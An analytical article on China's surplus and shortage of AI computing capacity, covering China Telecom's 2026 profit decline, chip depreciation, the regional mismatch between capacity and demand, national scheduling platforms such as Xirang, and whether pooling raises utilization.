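China Telecom's profit fell 14.9% in the first half of 2026, from 23.0 to 19.6 billion yuan, even as AI computing revenue nearly doubled. Most of the fall is probably unrelated to AI. On January 1 the value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband rose from 6% to 9%. If customers pay the same prices as before, the company keeps less of each payment.

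The tax effect can be estimated from the accounts. Mobile, wireline and smart-home services brought in 167.2 billion yuan. If the higher rate applied to all of it, the company lost:

167.2 × (1.09 ÷ 1.06 − 1) ≈ 4.7 billion yuan before income tax

Pre-tax profit fell by only 3.8 billion, so the tax change could explain the whole decline. This is consistent with the company's claim that profit grew on a comparable basis. But the estimate of the tax effect is on the high side, because voice calls were presumably already taxed at the higher rate. Operating profit fell by 5.6 billion, which is more than the estimated tax effect. Pre-tax profit fell less than operating profit mainly because investment income and profits from associated companies rose by about 1.5 billion. Unless the tax change also greatly reduced profit from business services, the core business weakened somewhat.

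Gao and Tang (2026), analysts at the broker Huatai, similarly blamed a 17% fall in first-quarter profit on both the tax and slower growth in traditional services. The other carriers' profits also fell in the first half. China Mobile's fell 6.3% while its computing revenue grew 14% to 52.9 billion yuan, according to CLS's *A-Share Leading Companies Set to Pay Over RMB 50 Billion in Dividends* (2026). China Unicom reported a 34.6% fall, which it attributed to the tax and the timing of staff benefits.

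The AI buildout has not yet done much visible damage to China Telecom's profit. Depreciation and amortization fell slightly, from 52.0 to 51.4 billion yuan. But construction in progress, which a company doesn't depreciate until it enters service, rose by 13 billion yuan in six months. Some of that is presumably computing equipment whose depreciation will reduce profit later.

Revenue from industrial digitalization, the accounting category that includes cloud and data center services, fell 6.6%. AI computing is growing quickly but is still too small to offset declines elsewhere.

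### The cost of being early

The strongest objection to building ahead is that chips age while they wait. If a chip has a useful life of five years and stands idle for the first two, its owner has to recover the whole price in three:

increase in chip cost per used hour = 5 ÷ (5 − 2) − 1 ≈ 67%

If the useful life were only three years, the same delay would triple the cost of each used hour. Newer chips would also have reached the market by then, so the owner would probably have to charge less despite the higher cost.

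Buying a chip a year early pays if *u* × *m* is greater than *d*, where *u* is the share of chip time that customers will buy in that year, *m* is the yearly income from a fully used chip after running costs, and *d* is the value the chip loses in a year. At 94% use, *m* has to be only 6% higher than *d*, but at 30% use it has to be more than three times *d*. Building ahead of demand can therefore be right for China Telecom but ruinous for a half-empty local center.

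Short construction times weaken the case for constructing buildings early. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers routinely deliver a 100-megawatt data center in under 12 months, so a company that waits for a customer loses a year at most. Chips are harder to get because export restrictions limit the supply, and a buyer who waits may find none. That is a good reason for a company with committed customers to buy early, but if a company has no customers, its chips lose value while they sit unused.

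### Why build when other chips are idle?

China Telecom's recent choices are hard to reconcile with its own doctrine. In 2025 it added 18 EFLOPS of capacity accessed from others and 11 EFLOPS of its own. In the first half of 2026 it added only about 3 EFLOPS from others and 24.8 EFLOPS of its own. If most of the country's chips were idle, it should have been able to rent them cheaply instead of buying so many new ones.

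The company's filings don't explain the choice. Neither the interim results nor the 2025 summary gives prices, contract lengths or minimum payments for the 48 EFLOPS that it accesses from others. "Accessed" may mean only that a center has connected to Xirang, with no promise that China Telecom will pay for anything. Some of these machines may belong to customers, since China Telecom also offers them the platform to manage their own equipment.

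China Telecom's balance sheet suggests that it rents little computing capacity on long leases. Its lease liabilities, which cover everything it leases, fell slightly in the first half of 2026, from 39.3 to 38.6 billion yuan. Capacity bought by the hour wouldn't appear there, so the company may still rent a lot for short periods.

Much of the idle capacity was probably a poor substitute for the carrier's own equipment, because the chips were in small clusters, in the wrong places or incompatible with customers' software. A state carrier may instead prefer to own its equipment for control or prestige, but that explanation is less likely.

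## The case that the capacity is mismatched and can be pooled

China can have too much computing capacity and too little at the same time if its idle chips are poor substitutes for the ones customers want. Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, told an industry summit in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Liang (2026) similarly writes in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, an article for the technology publication DIGITIMES, that advanced capacity is scarce while some lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused because of incompatible software, weak coordination and poor scheduling.

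On this view, computing capacity is underused mainly because it is poorly allocated, and the remedy is to pool capacity from many sites and send each job to a site that suits it. There is good evidence of poor allocation but much less that pooling fixes it, because officials and companies usually report how much capacity they have connected and rarely how much more of it customers now use.

### Chips and software

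Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's Ascend chips need a different one, CANN. CAICT's April 2026 report says companies moving a model between chips from different makers often face huge costs for rewriting and adapting code.

According to 郭, centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full and have already sold their new capacity, while most centers with lesser-known brands are idle. Mature software therefore seems to matter more than whether a chip is Chinese. 郭 also says that some high-end cards are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. If so, the rapid depreciation that critics warn about may mainly affect chips that few customers want.

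Guo's estimate of the overall shortage is less convincing. It compares about 2,577 EFLOPS of expected demand for high-end computing in 2026 with the 2,185 EFLOPS installed in June. But the installed figure includes every kind of AI chip, including idle ones, so it can't show whether particular chips are scarce. The national total had also passed 2,577 EFLOPS by the end of September.

### Western capacity and eastern users

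The table combines 郭's regional shares of AI capacity with the market estimates of demand that 郭 cites. The last column assumes that every job runs in its own region and that national use equals CAICT's 36.8%:

implied use = 36.8% × share of demand ÷ share of capacity

| Region | Share of capacity | Estimated share of demand | Implied use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | 55.9% | 74% | 49% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% | 42% |
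| West | 32.6% | 11% | 12% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% | 123% |

The west's share of capacity is three times its share of demand, so there is a geographic mismatch. But even the east would be only half full, so distance alone can't explain most of the idle capacity. This calculation is rough because it mixes shares of theoretical capacity with a rate based on card-hours.

Network delay is the usual objection to western sites. 郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Eastern Data, Western Computing aimed for at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager quoted in a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail said many facilities had missed the target, especially in the remote west.

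Distance accounts for only part of this delay. Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber per millisecond, so a 3,000-kilometer route adds about 30 milliseconds to a round trip. Carriers can reduce the rest with more direct routes and better equipment, but they can't cut the delay over that distance to 20 milliseconds.

Delay probably rules out western centers for fewer jobs than their critics suggest. It hardly matters for much AI work, since a chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer and a training job can run for weeks. It does matter for cloud gaming, which CAICT says usually needs a delay below 20 milliseconds, and for some functions of self-driving cars.

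Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar power, which is most plentiful in the west, so the government has reason to keep building there. Customers can also move closer to the computing centers. Xiong (2026) reports in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* that a satellite company built a ground station next to the center in Lichuan and can process its data on the spot.

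### Peak hours and the shift to inference

Zheng also described a mismatch in time. Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, and no time-of-use pricing encourages customers to shift their work. Suppose a service uses all its chips for 12 hours a day and 20% of them for the other 12. Its average use is 60%, yet it has no spare chips when demand is highest.

Pooling sites across China would do little to fill the capacity left idle at night, because the whole country keeps one official time and most users are awake during the same hours. Cheaper night rates would probably help more, since they would attract training runs and other jobs that can wait.

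Another mismatch arose because many owners planned their centers for training. A large training job needs thousands of closely connected chips, while inference can often run on small groups of chips near users. CAICT expects training's share of computing demand to fall from over 70% to under 30%. The share may already be that low. The research firm IDC, in a forecast that CAICT cites in a footnote, put training at 27.4% of China's AI computing in 2025, and 郭 puts it at 25%.

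DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, contributed to the shift by releasing R1 in January 2025. The open model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 but needed far less computing. Sixth Tone argues that this led other companies to pull back from developing their own models. It cites a count by the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, which found that only 10% of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024 were still investing actively in large-scale training. Most Chinese AI firms were instead adapting existing models, typically DeepSeek's.

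DeepSeek can't have started the glut, because complaints about idle centers began in 2023. It also gave some centers new inference work, including the one in Lichuan. A center planned for training can often take on other work. 郭 reports that the leading centers with about a thousand cards serve both training and inference and use 60% to 85% of their capacity, compared with 25% to 45% at most state-owned and western centers of that size.

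### From a scheduling platform to national monitoring

In June 2023, CAICT and China Telecom launched what they presented as the country's first national platform for scheduling computing power. *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform* (Liao, 2023) reports that it connected resources from Tianyi Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, and that its engine was meant to distribute work among them according to customers' needs. The platform predates much of the capacity that later stood idle, so it clearly didn't prevent the glut.

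The NDRC and other agencies then called for an overall rack utilization rate of at least 60% by the end of 2025, in the *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centers* (2024). In principle, cities with a rate below 50% could no longer plan new large data centers if they already had one running for a year.

Some press accounts misstate this target. Sixth Tone, for instance, describes it as getting 60% of data centers online. The plan also has a separate 60% target for the national hub regions' share of new capacity, so the two are easy to confuse.

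China appears to have met the rack target while many of its chips stood idle. The 50% rule may have encouraged some waste, because a city could qualify for new projects by filling its racks with servers that nobody had rented.

The industry ministry turned to connecting capacity in its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025). It wanted common standards and identifiers by 2026, as well as links between the public computing resources of leading companies. By 2028, standard connections should cover most public computing nationwide. The ministry named low utilization as one of the problems it wanted to solve, according to China News Service (2025), but the plan sets no utilization target.

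Policy advisers told Reuters that the network would sell surplus capacity. The NDRC also intended to screen new projects by requiring an agreement with a buyer and a minimum utilization rate, though Reuters' source didn't give the thresholds. By September 2026 the state-run Securities Times was describing a new approach in which projects need orders before they are approved and outside professionals run the centers (证券时报 (2026), in *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存*).

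Stricter approval may prevent more idle capacity than pooling does, because it can stop a bad project before anybody buys the chips. Its success depends on who places the orders, since an order from a company owned by the same local government would be weak evidence of real demand.

Monitoring has expanded quickly. The ministry's China Computing Power Platform covered 10 provinces, regions and cities in August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026, according to 新华网. It had more than 10,000 registered business users and over 2,000 listed products. It had collected billions of monitoring records, but the announcement did not include a utilization rate.

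A platform can monitor capacity without being able to send jobs to it. A Xinhua report of July 2026 says a national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected about 70% of the country's AI computing resources. CAICT's April report gives a figure of only "more than 100 EFLOPS" for the national computing internet platform, which uses the new identifiers. If the figure is close to 100, it is about 6% of national capacity at the end of 2025. The two reports may describe different platforms, but the gap suggests officials can see far more capacity than customers can readily book.

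Meanwhile, construction continues. China Daily reports that the ministry plans for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by the end of 2030. That is about 4.5 times the total in June 2026.

### How Xirang handles a job

Tianyi Cloud's own account (2024) and CAICT's description of similar platforms suggest that a job on Xirang passes through these steps:

1. The owner of a center registers its capacity and connects it through a software plug-in or gateway.
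2. The platform describes the capacity in common terms, such as owner, location, chip type and performance. Without this, customers can't compare an hour on one chip with an hour on another.
3. The customer submits a job, and the scheduler looks for capacity that suits it in chip type, price, location and network delay.
4. The customer's data and software move to the chosen site.
5. The site runs the job.
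6. The platform meters the work and bills for it, by the card-hour, for example.

CAICT gives the example of Singularity Lab (奇点实验室), a start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The start-up trained a large model on machines in Guizhou through a scheduling platform in Shenzhen, one of the cities for which Tianyi Cloud says it has built a computing network. The case shows that chips in western China can serve a customer in the east whose work doesn't depend on an instant response.

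By July 2026, Xirang supported 12 types of domestic AI chip, operated in 21 provinces and cities, and served 12 companies owned by the central government, including the oil companies Sinopec and CNOOC (中华网 (2026), in *算力调度、智能传输、星辰大模型*). The platform can send jobs to any of the 12 chip types, but a customer's program may need changes to run on some of them.

### When work can move

Moving data can take days or minutes, depending on the job and the connection. One petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. If a customer could use the whole line without interruption, the transfer would take:

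- at 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days
- at 400 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 20,000 seconds, or under six hours

Data transfer is a serious obstacle for some jobs but trivial for others. China Telecom has 400-gigabit links between the eight national hubs, but many customers share them, and the connection from a customer's office to the nearest hub may be much slower. A large video collection could take up a petabyte, whereas a company adapting a language model might need only a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

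Splitting one large training job between sites is much harder than sending the whole job to one site. The chips work through the training data in steps, and after each step they normally have to combine their results before continuing. If two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and send each other a full set of updates after every step, at two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 1.6 trillion bits per step. That takes 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

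If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they would be busy 6% of the time on the slower line and 71% on the faster one. Engineers can raise these percentages by overlapping computing with communication or exchanging updates less often. Still, the waiting is why a customer would pay more for one large cluster than for the same number of chips in ten small ones.

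CAICT reports that China Telecom and Huawei reduced the delay in cross-site training to 1.1 milliseconds in a test over about 100 kilometers. That is close to the physical minimum, since light in fiber needs about 1 millisecond for a round trip over that distance. The result makes pooling within a metropolitan region more plausible, but it is little evidence that centers in Guizhou could be pooled with those in Shanghai, where distance alone would add about 15 milliseconds.

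Splitting a job across different types of chips is even harder, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. 郭 says that computing efficiency drops sharply when operators link different types. The industry ministry's plan includes training across mixed clusters of up to 100,000 chips, but only as a research goal.

Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, promised in 2025 that users of the national network would not "need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer". The Tom's Hardware article *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* objects that Nvidia and Huawei systems can't work together as a single seamless cloud. It suggests that the network may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill Nvidia clusters but perhaps not Huawei ones.

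Both positions are too sweeping, because the difficulty of using unfamiliar chips depends on what the customer buys. Customers who buy tokens from a popular model do not need to think about the chips, because the operator has already adapted the model to them, but those who rent chips to run their own code still have to port it, and a scheduler cannot remove that work. Pooling will therefore probably fill unfamiliar chips with standard inference jobs first.

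### Has pooling raised use?

Moving existing work between sites doesn't raise average use. If one center is 90% full and another of the same size is 10% full, the average is 50%, and it stays at 50% after a scheduler moves jobs between them. Pooling raises the average only if the busier center had been turning customers away, or if lower prices and easier access attract new ones.

Some customers evidently do go unserved, since the most popular chips are sold out. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the November summit that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Taken literally, this would make pooling almost unnecessary. Supply grew 177% in the year to June 2026, so demand would have grown 531%, and a utilization rate of 36.8% would have risen to about 84% within a year:

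36.8% × (1 + 5.31) ÷ (1 + 1.77) ≈ 84%

No published national figure shows such a rise, though none measures 2026 separately. Xie's company also sells computing, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution.

The Xinhua report contains the only direct claim that pooling raised use. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan subsidiary of the server maker Sugon, said that scheduling across centers had taken utilization from under 50% to full load. Cao was describing a network with its core site in Zhengzhou, part of the National Supercomputing Internet, rather than Xirang. That rise means the network's workload more than doubled, so new demand must have arrived. Scheduling may have attracted it, but AI use was growing rapidly anyway. Cao also gave no dates and did not define full load.

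Other accounts describe capacity being connected to shared platforms. Shenzhen's platform brings together more than 130 resource pools with over 17 EFLOPS of AI capacity, but CAICT gives no utilization rate for them. In Sichuan, China Mobile connected more than 0.54 EFLOPS to a regional platform, and CAICT reports just over ten customers ordering online, which is evidence of trade, though on a very small scale.

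The evidence for Xirang has the same gap. China Telecom doesn't report how many card-hours customers have bought on the capacity it accesses from other owners. Tianyi Cloud says a university used Xirang to connect computers scattered across its departments and greatly improved how it ran them, but gives no figure for the improvement.

Tianyi Cloud's most concrete efficiency claim concerns its operating system, which can divide computing resources into smaller portions. 中华网 says this raises the density of a resource pool by 30%. For small inference jobs, sharing a chip this way could reduce waste without moving work between cities, if there are enough jobs to use the freed capacity.
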